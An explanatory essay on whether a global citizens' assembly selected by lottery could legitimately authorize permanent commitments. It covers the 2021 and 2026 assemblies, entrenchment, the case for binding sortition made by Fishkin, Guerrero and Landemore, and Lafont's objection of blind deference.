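# Could a global citizens' assembly authorize permanent commitments?

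## What a global citizens' assembly is, and what authorizing something permanent would require

A global citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people from many countries, chosen by lottery, who study a question of worldwide concern, discuss it over several weeks and agree on an answer. The form comes from local and national politics, where governments have convened citizens' assemblies on abortion, electoral reform, climate policy and other issues. By 2021 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, had almost 600 such exercises in its database. There have been two global assemblies on public policy, in 2021 and early 2026, and both ended in recommendations.

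Some of the people behind these assemblies want them to have a larger role. The Global Assembly (2022), the organization that ran the first one, gave as its long-term vision a permanent global assembly by 2030, with more than 10 million people taking part each year. A permanent assembly would eventually face the question of whether it may authorize decisions as well as recommend them. To authorize a decision is to make it valid for people who did not take part in it. A decision-maker claims a mandate by claiming that the people affected gave it that authority. The question is hardest for permanent commitments, which are decisions that their makers mean never to reverse or that nobody can reverse in practice. Elected parliaments already have trouble justifying attempts to bind their successors, and a hundred unelected people would have even more to justify.

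### How an assembly works

Choosing people for a public task by lottery is called sortition. Ancient Athens filled most of its offices this way, and Venice used lots in electing its doge. Modern organizers usually run the lottery in two stages. According to the OECD, the convening authority first sends invitations to a very large number of people chosen at random, and a second lottery then draws the members from those who volunteer.

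In the second draw, organizers use stratified selection, adjusting the lottery so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, education and region. They do this because volunteers are rarely a cross-section of the public, and because small groups vary a good deal by luck alone. For example, an unadjusted draw of 100 people from a population that is half female gives 40 women or fewer, or 60 or more, about one time in eighteen.

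Political scientists class citizens' assemblies as mini-publics, which are deliberating groups chosen to resemble a population. Another kind is the deliberative poll, in which organizers survey a random sample of people, let them hear evidence and discuss it, and then survey them again. The question of authority arises for assemblies in particular because they end with a text their members have adopted, while a deliberative poll ends with a measurement of opinion.

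The OECD's standard sequence starts with a public authority that has a problem to solve. Assembly members begin with a learning phase, in which they settle the values that should guide them and hear from experts and interested parties. In the deliberation phase, they weigh this evidence and look for common ground with the help of facilitators, then draft recommendations in their own words. They aim for what the OECD calls "rough consensus", a proposal that a large proportion of members can at least live with. Members vote either as a step toward that consensus or as a fallback when they can't reach it.

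Then the authority responds to each recommendation and gives its reasons. This step matters for permanence because it means the ordinary design has a decision-maker outside the assembly. Under the OECD's definition, members develop recommendations "for a public authority". If an assembly made the final decision itself, nobody outside it would be responsible for rejecting a recommendation based on evidence that the members had misunderstood or the organizers had chosen badly.

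### The assemblies of 2021 and 2026

The first global assembly had no public authority behind it. *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis*, an evaluation by Curato, Chalaye and colleagues (2023), describes it as a civil society initiative. The organizers wrote that they had begun without an institutional mandate because no international institution was calling for such a body.

The Global Assembly's 100 members met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, from 7 October to 18 December 2021, according to its document *The Core Assembly process*. Two left before the end. A committee of expert advisers had chosen their question, which was how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way". The members did most of their work in groups of four to six people from neighbouring time zones and met in plenary sessions on Saturdays.

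The members spent the first two weeks mainly learning about the climate, biodiversity and the institutions that govern both. In the second half of October they drafted an interim declaration and approved it on 30 October, two days before some of them presented it at COP26, the United Nations climate conference in Glasgow. The members followed the conference online, proposed topics for further sessions, revised the text and approved the final version on 18 December.

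Any mandate would have to rest on that vote. Before it, notetakers in 20 breakout rooms wrote down what members said. Four editors and a coordinator grouped similar comments into one draft, which the editors revised after the rooms commented on it. Members then voted to approve or reject each statement, or abstained, and explained their choice. A statement needed a simple majority to pass. If one failed, the editors were to rewrite it in light of the objections and put it to another vote, as often as time allowed, and drop it if it never passed. Every statement passed in the first round.

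That clean record is probably weaker evidence than it seems. The text went through rounds of redrafting before the vote, and each round gave the editors a chance to remove wording that members disliked. The final yes vote shows that most members could accept the resulting text, but not how they would have chosen among sharply different options, as a decision about a permanent commitment would often require.

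The resulting text, the Global Assembly's *People's Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth*, has seven clauses, and its preamble names world leaders and decision-makers as the main audience. The members wanted governments to affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and to divide responsibility according to countries' means and past contributions. They also wanted legal protection of nature against ecocide, the large-scale destruction of ecosystems, and support for poorer countries and people during the move to clean energy. In Clause 4, which comes closest to a lasting rule, the members called for adding a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

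The second assembly had a link to a government from the start, because it supported efforts by Brazil, which held the presidency of the COP30 climate conference, to create a citizens' track in the climate talks. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* says that a coalition of governments, organizations and civil society groups organized it. The Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* says that the 105 members came from more than 60 countries. The schedule in the Global Citizens' Assembly's *The Civic Assembly* listed 14 three-hour online sessions between 17 January and 14 March 2026. The question was what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share, eat and use food, so that everyone has enough while the world deals with climate change. Members began with the present state of food systems, then considered the future they wanted, and finished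 with the trade-offs between ways of getting there, including who would lose from each.

Their answer was a set of recommendations, which the organizers published as the Global Citizens' Assembly's *22 Calls to Action*. Each call had at least 85% support, according to Rich Wilson's *How 105 citizens helped shape the world's food and climate agenda* (Democracy Without Borders, 2026). If all 105 members voted, at least 90 supported each call. Wilson is an officer of the Iswe Foundation, one of the bodies behind the assembly, so the figure comes from the organizers' side.

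The calls were substantive. The one that took longest to reach was for at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practice instead of output. Members also voted to protect forests and phase down industrial animal farming, a position whose support shifted by 29 percentage points during the deliberations. A shift of that size shows that the weeks of discussion had an effect. It could reflect learning or the influence of whoever selected the evidence, and we cannot tell which from the number alone.

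### From advice to the last word

Both global assemblies gave advice and left the decisions to others. The organizers of the 2026 assembly described its members as developing recommendations for decision-makers. But national and local governments have tried some of the options between giving advice and making the final decision.

An assembly can control the agenda. *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy*, Chwalisz's guide for public officials, has the best examples. In Ostbelgien, the small German-speaking region of Belgium, a standing council of 24 people chosen by lottery selects the issues. Separate panels of 25 to 50 citizens then work out recommendations, which the regional parliament has to debate at least twice, and the council tracks what happens to them. In Paris, an assembly of 100 residents picks the issue for a citizens' jury, and the jury's draft bill goes to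 the city council. Members of such bodies can force politicians to take up a question they would rather avoid, but the politicians still decide the answer.

An assembly's decision can also be subject to ratification, meaning that it takes force only after a later vote or formal consent. In 2004 the government of British Columbia promised to hold a referendum on whatever electoral system a citizens' assembly recommended. The assembly proposed a new system, and 57.7% of voters backed it the next year, but the government had required 60%, so the proposal failed. Ireland's assemblies, which advocates cite more often, had somewhat less power. They made recommendations on abortion and other questions, and parliament decided whether to call referendums.

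Deciding with final effect is much rarer. None of the eight models in Chwalisz's guide lets its members make the final decision on a law. In the United States, a criminal jury's acquittal is final because the prosecution cannot appeal it, but the jury decides only one case, under laws that other people made. Athenian courts, which were panels of several hundred citizens drawn by lot, could strike down decrees that the popular assembly had passed, and their verdicts could not be appealed. A global assembly with final effect would resemble an Athenian court more than anything in current practice. One large difference is that the Athenian jurors and the citizens whose decrees they annulled belonged to the same city, which could pass a new decree the following month.

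### How permanent is permanent?

Entrenching a rule means making it harder to change than ordinary rules, sometimes to the point of forbidding any change. Some acts last without a rule to protect them.

| Kind of commitment | What it takes to undo it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary law | A simple majority in a later parliament | France's climate law of 2021, which a citizens' convention had influenced |
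| Clause that needs a special majority | Agreement well beyond a simple majority | The United Nations Charter: amendments need two-thirds of member states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council |
| Unamendable clause | A new constitution, or a break with the legal order | Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, which puts the principle of human dignity and the federal system beyond amendment |
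| Physically irreversible act | Nothing can | The radio message that the Arecibo telescope sent toward the star cluster M13 in 1974 |

Laws and constitutions, including unamendable clauses, last only as long as people honour them. Germany's Basic Law protects some principles from amendment, but its final article allows Germans to replace it with a new constitution. Lawyers dispute whether the protected principles would bind the new constitution. Later generations can therefore escape a bad entrenched rule, although doing so may be slow and dangerous. The Arecibo signal, by contrast, could not be recalled even by a unanimous vote of humanity, because it is travelling at the speed of light and nobody can catch up with it.

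The legal form of a decision is therefore a poor guide to how permanent it is. A parliament can repeal an ordinary law that allows a company to clear an ancient forest, but repeal will not bring back the forest or any species that lived only there. Whether an assembly is making a permanent commitment depends on the decision's consequences as well as the rules for amending it.

Entrenchment also lets a narrow majority in an assembly bind a larger one later. Under the 2021 rules, 51 of 100 members could adopt a statement. If that statement had been a clause that only three-quarters of some later body could repeal, those 51 people would have put it beyond the reach of a later majority of 74 in 100. The 85% support for the 2026 calls would clear the two-thirds or three-quarters that constitutions commonly require. But that was 85% of 105 people, and constitutions require those special majorities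 among elected legislators, states or voters.

There is also no world constitution in which to entrench a clause. A global rule would have to be a treaty or a set of matching national laws, and many treaties let states withdraw, as the Paris Agreement does on a year's notice. In practice, therefore, the commitments a global body could most easily make permanent are physical ones, where mistakes are also hardest to repair. Even advocates have been careful here. *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing*, a 2020 proposal about a technology that can change what people pass on to their descendants, argues that a global assembly of lay citizens could inform governance, but does not seek the power to decide for it.

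### What a claim to authorize has to show

If a future global assembly voted for a permanent, worldwide ban on some technology, its defenders would have to show four things before they could say the vote settled the matter. Success on one would not make up for failure on another.

Authorizing something permanent would require showing that the assembly stands for the people affected. According to the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and a permanent global ban affects everyone. With 105 members, each would stand for nearly 80 million people. Organizers work hard to make the group resemble the world, but a person can resemble others without having any right to commit them. The 2021 documents differ on whether members represented anyone else. In the preamble to their declaration, the members wrote that the lottery had selected them "to represent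 the interests of the citizens". In the Global Assembly's *Facilitation Guide of the 2021 Core Assembly*, the organizers wrote that members "represented only themselves" and together approximated a sample of humanity. Members who represent only themselves can provide valuable information about what people like them think after weeks of study, but this falls short of a mandate.

The defenders would also need to show that nobody steered the procedure. Somebody has to write the question, pick the experts, translate, and turn hundreds of comments into a draft, and in 2021 advisers and staff did much of this. When the result is advice, moderate steering does limited harm because officials can discount it. When the result is final, the people who set the question and chose the evidence may have made much of the decision. If it is also permanent, no later assembly with different organizers can correct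 for their influence.

Even if the sample were excellent and the procedure clean, people outside the assembly could still ask why they should obey it. Good judgment alone would not give the assembly a right to their obedience, just as a doctor may know what a patient ought to do and still have no right to force the treatment on anyone. Citizens of a democracy can usually be told that they voted, or that they can vote the decision-makers out next time. The billions of people outside a global assembly had only a near-equal chance of a seat, at odds of about one in 80 million. The organizers of the 2026 assembly believe that lottery selection, together with long duration and professional facilitation, provides "a particular type of legitimacy". It may, but it is hard to say whether legitimacy of that type gives outsiders a reason to comply or only a reason to listen.

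Finally, the assembly's authority would have to extend to people who are not yet born. They will live under a permanent decision for far longer than anyone alive, but no lottery can select them as members. The organizers of the 2021 assembly tried to get members to think about them. In the opening session, facilitators had each member mark seven generations on a timeline, from great-grandparents to great-grandchildren, and talk about their hopes for the youngest. The members then named all future generations among those for whom they were writing. This concern may lead to good decisions on behalf of future people, but it doesn't give them a say. With ordinary laws the problem shrinks over time, because later generations can repeal what they dislike. They could not repeal a permanent commitment, so its defenders need another way to justify binding people who had no say in it.

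### Indirect evidence and four views

Nobody asked either global assembly to make a permanent commitment. The 2021 members came closest when they proposed an addition to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, but they were asking others to act, and the Declaration is a 1948 UN General Assembly resolution that does not bind states as a treaty would. All the evidence on the main question is therefore indirect. The two global assemblies can show how closely a lottery can match the world's population, who controlled the proceedings and whether outsiders paid attention. National assemblies can show how publics react when a mini-public proposes something large, although voters or a parliament could still refuse those proposals.

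There are roughly four views on this question. Some defenders of sortition hold that a well-drawn and well-informed random sample may decide for everyone, because its members reach the judgment that the whole public would reach with the same time and evidence. Critics such as the philosopher Cristina Lafont reply that an assembly may advise but never bind, since obeying it would require blind deference, her term for having to obey others whose judgment one can neither check nor influence. Others would let an assembly write a proposal that takes effect only once the public has ratified it in a vote or states have consented. A fourth group objects to permanence itself, arguing that nobody alive, whether they hold power by lottery, election or referendum, may settle a matter for good on behalf of future generations.

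## The view that a random sample can decide for everyone

Most defenders of rule by lottery have had national politics in mind. The main parts of their case come from James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford; Alexander Guerrero, a philosopher at Rutgers; and Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale. Fishkin would give lottery-chosen bodies the least power and Guerrero probably the most, but the three writers' arguments are compatible and make a stronger case together than any one does alone.

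### Where the argument comes from

In ordinary opinion polls, people often make up their answers on the spot, because someone with one vote among millions has little reason to study a policy. Fishkin devised the deliberative poll in the late 1980s to address this weakness. A random sample of people answer a survey, receive balanced briefings, question rival experts, and then answer the survey again. Since the sample represented the public at the start and only its conditions changed, Fishkin concludes that the second set of answers shows what the whole public would think under those conditions.

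This is a claim about evidence, and Fishkin has mostly used it to argue that random samples should influence decisions. A review essay, *The Theoretical Debate about the Sortition Turn*, places him among those who see sortition as a complement to existing institutions. His method has gone furthest in Mongolia, where a 2017 law requires a deliberative poll before parliament amends the constitution, though parliament still votes on the amendment.

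Guerrero wants the sample itself to make law because he thinks elections fail whether or not politicians do what voters want (*The Promise and Peril of Single-Issue Legislatures*, 2021). If politicians do what voters want, he argues, they are following people who know very little about the policies in question. If they don't, elections are supposed to punish them, but voters can't hold a representative to account without knowing what the representative has done or whether it was any good. Rich and powerful interests then get their way, which Guerrero calls capture.

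His remedy, in the 2024 book *Lottocracy*, is to replace the elected legislature with about 20 panels, each responsible for one subject such as health care or trade. In the version for the US federal government, according to Boston Review's critical review, also titled *Lottocracy*, each panel has 450 members serving three years, and a lottery replaces a third of them every year. The members pick from proposals from advocacy and citizens' groups, hear experts and interested parties, deliberate and vote.

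In UVA Law's *Free Range Podcast Alex Guerrero* (2023), Guerrero said that panels chosen by lottery would "directly enact policy", and complained that politicians can easily ignore assemblies that only make recommendations. He also argued that lotteries become more attractive as political communities grow, because voters in a very large community are less able to understand the issues or monitor the people they elect. If he is right, the case for lotteries should be stronger for the whole world than for any single country.

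In *Deliberative Democracy as Open, Not (Just) Representative Democracy*, Landemore (2017) responds to the objection that an unelected legislature can't be democratic by testing electoral government against five criteria proposed by the political scientist Robert Dahl. She argues that elections let people consent to power but not exercise it. Even with universal suffrage and equal votes, electoral government fails three of the criteria, in her view, because it does not give ordinary citizens an effective part in decisions, control of the agenda, or an informed understanding of the issues.

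Landemore (2020), in *Open Democracy*, bases representation on access. On this account, a lottery is democratic because everyone has an equal chance of being picked. She treats legitimacy as a separate question, which depends on whether a majority has explicitly or tacitly authorized the arrangement. Her system also allows referendums, so people outside the assembly would have some way to overrule it.

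### The argument in five steps

Put together, the case for binding power runs roughly as follows, although none of the three states it in exactly this form.

1. Everyone affected by a decision is entitled to an equal share in making it, and an equal chance of a seat is such a share.
2. A large enough group chosen by lottery contains the population's interests and outlooks in about the right proportions.
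3. After learning and deliberating, the group reaches the judgment that the whole population would reach under the same conditions.
4. That judgment is a better guide to action than the public's unconsidered opinion or the decisions of elected politicians.
5. If a body gives everyone an equal share and delivers the public's considered judgment, its decisions bind people who were not on it.

If all five premises hold, a random sample can decide for everyone. Premise 1 needs some arithmetic and is discussed separately below. Premise 2 depends on sample size and recruitment, and a hundred people may well be too few.

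Premise 3 is hard to check, because nobody can put the whole public through the process. The public also would not deliberate under "the same conditions" as an assembly. If all of humanity took up a question for two months, there would be campaigns, advertising, strikes and sermons, and people would respond to those too. The sample shows how people would judge if each of them had a quiet room, a facilitator and a few patient strangers to talk to. That is worth knowing, but no actual public will ever make that judgment.

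The reviewer for Boston Review challenges premise 4, granting that anyone can learn to assess policy with enough time and training but doubting that a few years is enough when 54% of Americans read at a sixth-grade level. Powerful interests could also influence the experts who teach the members, or flood a panel with proposals, since few other people have the time and money to write them. And if informed judgment is what matters, it isn't obvious why experts shouldn't decide instead.

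Defenders have a good answer to that last point. Experts can say what a policy will probably do, but, as *Global citizen deliberation on genome editing* argues, knowledge does not entitle anyone to make value judgments for a broader public. So premise 4 is fairly strong when the dispute is about whose losses matter most, and weaker when it depends on technical forecasts. A permanent ban on a technology would involve a lot of both kinds of dispute.

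The argument depends most on premise 5, which has the least support. Even a pollster who could predict perfectly how a woman would vote after a month of study would have no right to vote in her place. Lafont's charge of blind deference starts from this difference between knowing what people would decide and being entitled to decide for them.

Guerrero offers an analogy that might support the view that a random sample can decide for everyone. *Lottocracy*, a philosopher's review of his book (Greene, 2026), describes his example of a plane crash in which the few uninjured passengers suddenly have to make decisions for all the stranded survivors. Nobody appointed them, yet they seem to have some authority. But the case is persuasive largely because the injured can't act for themselves and somebody has to act soon, so it supports authority in an emergency better than authority in general.

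Landemore requires majority authorization, which would give a randomly chosen assembly the authority that random selection alone does not. In a single country, voters could approve a constitution that gives lottery-chosen panels the power to legislate, and that approval would then extend to each panel's decisions. But no global majority has ever authorized anything, and it is hard to argue that people have tacitly authorized a body most of them have never heard of.

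### A lottery for a world without elections

In 2011 the political scientists John Dryzek, André Bächtiger and Karolina Milewicz proposed a deliberative global citizens' assembly, ten years before anyone held one. They were arguing mainly against a popularly elected world parliament. *The Global Climate Assembly* (De Pryck, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) summarizes their objections. The United States would resist a rival to its own institutions, and China might see competitive elections for a world body as a threat to its sovereignty. It would be hard to find one electoral system that suited such a varied public. Each member would also have so many constituents, 12 million in a parliament of 700, for example, that accountability would mean little.

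A lottery avoids most of this, since no government has to hold an election. The 2011 paper also argues that people without constituencies would take a longer view. In *Towards Global Cooperation* (2020), Vlerick argues that diplomats arrive with fixed national positions and answer to politicians who fear losing power, whereas assembly members have no office to protect and have to justify their views to people from other countries.

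His evidence includes World Wide Views, citizen meetings held around the world before the 2015 Paris climate conference. In those meetings, 79% of participants wanted their country to take strong measures even if others did not. But participants gave up nothing by saying so, and each group met for one day and included only people from one country, so the result is weak evidence of how a global body would settle a real conflict of interest.

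These authors would give a global assembly modest authority. The 2011 proposal allowed for advisory assemblies that dealt with one issue at a time. Vlerick thinks an assembly's proposals could gain "teeth" from their perceived legitimacy even if they remained advice. He favours a layered design in which national and regional assemblies of 50 to 1,500 people supply the members of a global assembly of 800, which the United Nations would add to its existing institutions. A more recent plan described by Democracy Without Borders would let any UN body convene an advisory global assembly, though the UN body might have to respond.

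The genome editing proposal of 2020 is the most relevant to permanence because it deals with inheritable changes. Dryzek, Bächtiger and their 23 co-authors argued that global decisions need public participation to be legitimate, and that elected representation cannot provide it because such representation "is unavailable" at the global level. They proposed an assembly of at least 100 people that would first consider whether there should be global principles, and then what they should be.

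But the assembly "would not legislate", and its report would be a "first draft of informed global public opinion". Dianne Nicol, a law professor and co-author, said in Wellcome Connecting Science's *Wellcome Genome Campus Society and Ethics Research lead on a UK citizens' assembly* that the assembly's goal should not be to answer whether to prohibit heritable editing. Some of this restraint may be tactical, since governments would probably not welcome a plan to overrule them. Still, the proposal was for an assembly without final authority, even on a matter this lasting.

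Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made a more ambitious proposal in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. They suggested that the UN commission a global assembly to agree on the boundaries of AI and write a universal bill of rights to guide its development, with local assemblies making the detailed policy. They wrote that the bill of rights "should inform" development, which does not imply that it would bind anyone. The case for a binding global assembly is therefore an extrapolation, which gives the power that Guerrero wants for national panels to the kind of body that Dryzek and his colleagues designed to advise.

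### One chance in 83 million

In *Federated Assemblies*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) define the equal-chance requirement as a selection probability of *n*/*N* for each person, where *n* is the number of seats and *N* is the population. They suggest reading this as an ideal of "equality of power". With 100 seats and about 8.3 billion people, the probability is one in 83 million.

The lottery gives each person very little influence, but about as much as a world referendum would if nobody could predict the result. Suppose every level of support from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The chance that one person's vote decides the outcome is then about one divided by the number of voters, which is one in 8.3 billion in a referendum of everyone in the world. In the lottery, a person has one chance in 83 million of getting a seat and, once seated, about one chance in 100 of casting the deciding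 vote, so the combined chance is also about one in 8.3 billion. The referendum gives each person more influence than the lottery if everyone expects a very close result.

Guerrero defends the lottery by citing a person's lifetime odds of serving in some lottery-chosen institution. According to Greene, he puts those odds at roughly 12% and considers them more meaningful than the tiny chance of swinging an election. That figure requires many more seats than his 20 federal panels would provide. They would take in 3,000 new members a year, giving each of about 265 million American adults roughly a 1 in 1,500 chance of serving over 60 years, so the 12% presumably also counts state and local bodies.

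A global assembly of 100, meeting every year with new members, would give each person a one in 1.4 million chance of serving over the same 60 years. Matching Guerrero's 12% would take about 18 million seats a year. The Global Assembly hopes to involve more than 10 million people annually, which is not so far from that, but nearly all of them would presumably sit in local meetings rather than in the body that votes.

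An extreme case shows that an equal chance at power is not a share of power. If a lottery picked one person to rule the world for life, everyone would have the same one in 8.3 billion chance of winning. The winner would decide everything, so each person's chance of being decisive would be the same as in the referendum. Yet nobody would say that humanity had shared power, because a fair procedure would have given all of it to one person. The reviewer for Boston Review makes the same point with a more realistic case, a lottery at age 18 for a lifelong seat in the legislature, which would be just as equal as Guerrero's plan but hardly democratic.

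An equal chance of selection makes the draw fair, but it doesn't mean that the people who weren't chosen have any power afterwards. The same reviewer estimates that Guerrero's federal system would leave about 99.997% of citizens with no direct influence on policy at any given time, and a global assembly would leave out everyone but its hundred members. Voters on the losing side of an election at least add to a total that politicians study. So when a single assembly decides a single question, the lottery seems closer to withholding power fairly than to sharing it.

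Even the fairness is limited in practice, because someone with inherited money can accept a seat more easily than someone caring for a sick grandparent. Some scholars of global assemblies have also begun to question whether everyone should have an equal chance of selection. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2024), in *How to constitute global citizens' forums*, write that a "largely unexamined consensus" on random selection has fractured, and they compare random selection with choosing people for their range of viewpoints or because an issue affects them. Those methods might improve the discussion, but they would weaken premise 1. Farsan Ghassim, an Oxford researcher, told a panel covered by Democracy Without Borders that "any deviation from randomness chips away at legitimacy".

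### What rotation does, and what permanence removes

Defenders can answer the ruler-for-life example by pointing to the short terms they propose. With enough rotation, each person's chance of ruling becomes closer to an actual turn. Guerrero's members leave after three years, and *Politics without politicians* (Landemore 2026) presents people chosen by lottery as temporary stewards, in contrast to career politicians. In Athens, a citizen could serve on the Council of Five Hundred for only one year at a time and at most twice in his life, so a large share of citizens had a turn.

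Rotation also lets a later panel correct an earlier one, which a permanent commitment prevents. If 55% of humanity would reject a proposal after deliberation, a purely random panel of 100 would still give it a majority about 13% of the time. If the proposal became an ordinary law, a new panel the following year would have about an 80% chance of producing a majority to repeal it.

Rotating the panels protects the majority when laws can be repealed, but if the result is permanent, it gives a persistent minority repeated chances to win. Supporters who lose this year can try again with next year's panel, and they only have to win once. Over ten annual panels they would have about a 76% chance of success, even though most people would reject the proposal every time.

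Permanence also weakens premise 1. A person who misses a seat this year can normally hope for one when the question comes up again, but after a permanent decision it won't. Later members still get their turn, but they can't decide this question. People not yet born lose more, and a lottery among the living can't solve the problems their claims raise.

Guerrero's own advice on reform fits poorly with permanent decisions because it assumes there will be later attempts. In the UVA Law interview, he recommended trying lottery-chosen bodies at a small scale first, seeing what goes wrong and continuing to reflect on it. Two other proposals rest on the same assumption. The layered design that Vlerick favours ends each round with a council of 100 to 300 members who discuss how to improve the next one, and the genome editing paper suggests reconvening assemblies with different citizens to reconsider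 earlier principles.

Permanence weakens premises 3 and 4 less. A well-run assembly's judgment would still be good evidence of what informed people now think about a permanent commitment, and a government would be foolish to ignore it. But much of the case for letting the assembly bind everyone else was that others would get a turn to decide and could change the answer.

### The best reply

The strongest defence of this view is that somebody will make irreversible decisions whether or not anyone has a perfect right to, so the assembly should be compared with whoever else might decide. A laboratory might release insects carrying a gene drive, a genetic alteration that spreads through a wild population, and have no way to recall them. Waiting can be irreversible too, if the disease the insects carry kills people in the meantime. Irreversibility counts against a decision by a company, a single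 government or a hundred people drawn from the whole world, but of the three, the hundred seem to have the best claim to decide.

Defenders could also try to correct errors before the decision, by requiring approval from three new panels in succession, each with different organizers. The proposal that 55% of people would reject would then pass about one time in 400, while one that 70% would support would pass almost every time. Leaving several years between panels would also allow time for new evidence.

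This would be an improvement, but it guards mainly against unlucky draws and biased organizers. Three panels from the same generation may share the same mistake, and no later panel will be able to correct it once its consequences appear. The comparative argument also applies only when someone must make an irreversible choice now. Often there is a third option, such as a temporary ban that later panels can renew or lift. Where that would work, the reasons for trusting a rotating lottery also favor the temporary ban.

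## The view that an assembly may advise but not bind

Cristina Lafont is the best-known critic of giving mini-publics binding power. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she accepts for the sake of argument that organizers can draw a sample that mirrors the population, and that its members will decide more wisely than an inattentive public. She still objects because everyone outside the assembly would have to obey its decisions.

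On this view, a law coerces people, so its makers owe those subject to it reasons they can accept. An assembly's members come to accept its decision by learning and deliberating, which outsiders have not done. An outsider therefore can't know whether she would have joined the majority of members or the minority. If she has to obey anyway, she is deferring blindly and so is not governing herself. Every step of this argument has drawn replies, many of them in a 2020 special issue of the *Journal of Deliberative Democracy*.

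### Reasons owed to everyone who must obey

Lafont (2020) argues in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* that lawmakers can't ignore citizens' views the way scientists can ignore a theory refuted long ago, because lawmakers impose their conclusions on people with an equal right to make the law. Her example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. Even if she is certain that he is wrong, she owes him an answer to the objections he actually has, so that he can come to accept the rule instead of merely submitting to it. Answering him also means that he might change her mind, as he might well do if the rule were against a vegan diet.

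The political philosopher Robert Goodin replies that no society could get everyone to endorse every law, and that Lafont herself settles for much less. She accepts a law that some people reject, as long as they can contest it and demand proper reasons. Goodin argues that these dissenters are then endorsing a procedure, and that people could endorse majority voting or a panel chosen by lottery in much the same way. He also thinks the right to contest a law is little comfort to someone who goes to court and loses. Lafont answers that the losers receive the court's reasons, whereas a secret ballot would give them only a vote count. Even a small group, she argues, can attack those reasons later and reopen the question.

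In *A Citizen-Centered Theory* (2020), the Harvard political scientist Jane Mansbridge objects to treating legitimacy as all or nothing. She argues that it has several sources, among them political equality, participation and the quality of decisions, and that no real government fully achieves any of them. On this account, a binding assembly that left most people out would lose some legitimacy but might gain some by deliberating carefully. Lafont accepts that legitimacy has more than one source, but in *Sticking to the Long Road of Participatory Democracy*, a reply to other critics, she denies that citizens should have to choose between self-government and better decisions.

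Mansbridge seems to be right about ordinary laws, which most people regard as legitimate to varying degrees. But we still need to know how much legitimacy a given decision requires, and a permanent one presumably requires more than a parking regulation. Her view replaces Lafont's prohibition with a heavy burden of proof, but a global assembly may still be unable to meet that burden for permanent commitments.

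### The members change and outsiders do not

Supporters of binding panels value them because the lottery makes members representative of the public and deliberation removes ignorance and prejudice. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative and Participatory?*, argues that deliberation also makes the members less representative. They think roughly what the public thinks before they deliberate but often not afterwards, and there would be little point in convening them if their views stayed the same.

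The changes can be large. In a deliberative poll that Lafont cites, support for privatizing Japan's pension system fell from 69% to 35%. If those participants had been a legislature, they would have rejected a plan that about two-thirds of them, and presumably of the public, had favoured when they arrived. They may well have been right to reject it, but they could not have claimed to voice the will of the Japanese people, most of whom had heard none of the evidence. Lafont calls members who claim to speak for the people after such a shift usurpers.

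Defenders of binding assemblies reply that she exaggerates the gap. Members are still nurses and bus drivers who will go home and live under whatever they decide. Anyone can read up on pensions and change their mind without joining an elite, and elected legislators also know more about bills than their voters do. These points are true, and they answer the charge that members become a new ruling class, but not the narrower objection that outsiders have not been through whatever changed the members' minds. After a bus driver spends two months studying pensions, other drivers cannot tell from his occupation what he now thinks or whether they would agree.

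### Would an outsider have agreed?

Assembly members rarely all agree on contested questions. If they did, an outsider might reasonably guess that she would have reached the same conclusion. But the members who lost the vote heard the same experts and deliberated for just as long, and Lafont sees no more reason for an outsider to identify with the majority than with them. Someone who trusts Oxfam's advice on poverty can't also trust a chamber of commerce's opposite advice, and an assembly that mirrors society will include people who agree with each.

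This is somewhat overstated. Suppose that after deliberation every level of public support from 0 to 100% is equally likely, and that an outsider knows nothing about how her views differ from other people's. If the whole public deliberated and voted, she would be on the winning side 75% of the time. A purely random panel of 101 would reach the decision she would have favoured 74.8% of the time. So she has some reason to expect a panel to agree with her, almost as much as she would have with a vote of the whole deliberating public.

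But people usually know something about how they differ. A member of a small religious minority may expect to lose on nearly every question that touches her faith, and an average over humanity doesn't help her. As a better guide, Goodin suggests looking at how many of the members who started with one's own opinion changed it. A deliberative poll with several hundred participants can show this for fairly large groups. In a global assembly of 105, however, a proportional draw would give Nigeria about three members, so a Nigerian farmer might find one member who started with her opinion, or none.

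### Three kinds of deference

Much of the dispute turns on what makes deference blind. Lafont separates three meanings of the word and objects mainly to political blindness.

| Kind of blindness | What the person lacks | Example | Lafont's view |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Political | Any reason to expect the decision to match the one she would make if she were informed | A voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin | Incompatible with self-government |
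| Reflective | Any reason at all for deferring to this person or body | Someone obeys a stranger out of habit | Removes control, but having some reason to defer does not restore it |
| Informational | Knowledge of the issue | Someone follows her party's line on bank regulation without studying it | Acceptable if she has reason to think the party shares her aims |

Lafont therefore accepts representation and people's reliance on those who know more. A voter who follows her party on bank regulation may be wrong about the party, but she
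 chose it for its values, whereas she cannot choose the members of an assembly selected by lottery.

Goodin tests these distinctions with two imaginary citizens who both accept majority decisions. One has read a proof that, under certain conditions, majority rule gives each person her way as often as possible. The other believes that the majority is most likely to be correct. Lafont agrees that the first citizen is not deferring blindly, since she expects the results to match her own values more often than not. But Lafont thinks the second citizen is deferring blindly, because a correct decision might go against everything she cares about.

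Lafont thinks the second citizen can't simply adopt whatever the majority decides as her own view, however highly she values correctness. In Lafont's example, which is close to the choices a global assembly might face, a majority approves editing genes in human embryos. Someone who accepts this on trust doesn't know whether to believe that editing is harmless, or that it is dangerous but worth the risk. The two beliefs would commit her to different positions on other questions, so she can obey the decision but can't adopt it as her own view.

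If an assembly publishes its reasons, an outsider who finds them convincing is relying on her own judgment, as Lafont points out, and one who finds them unconvincing gains no reason to obey. Published reasons are useful in either case, but they would be just as useful if the assembly only gave advice.

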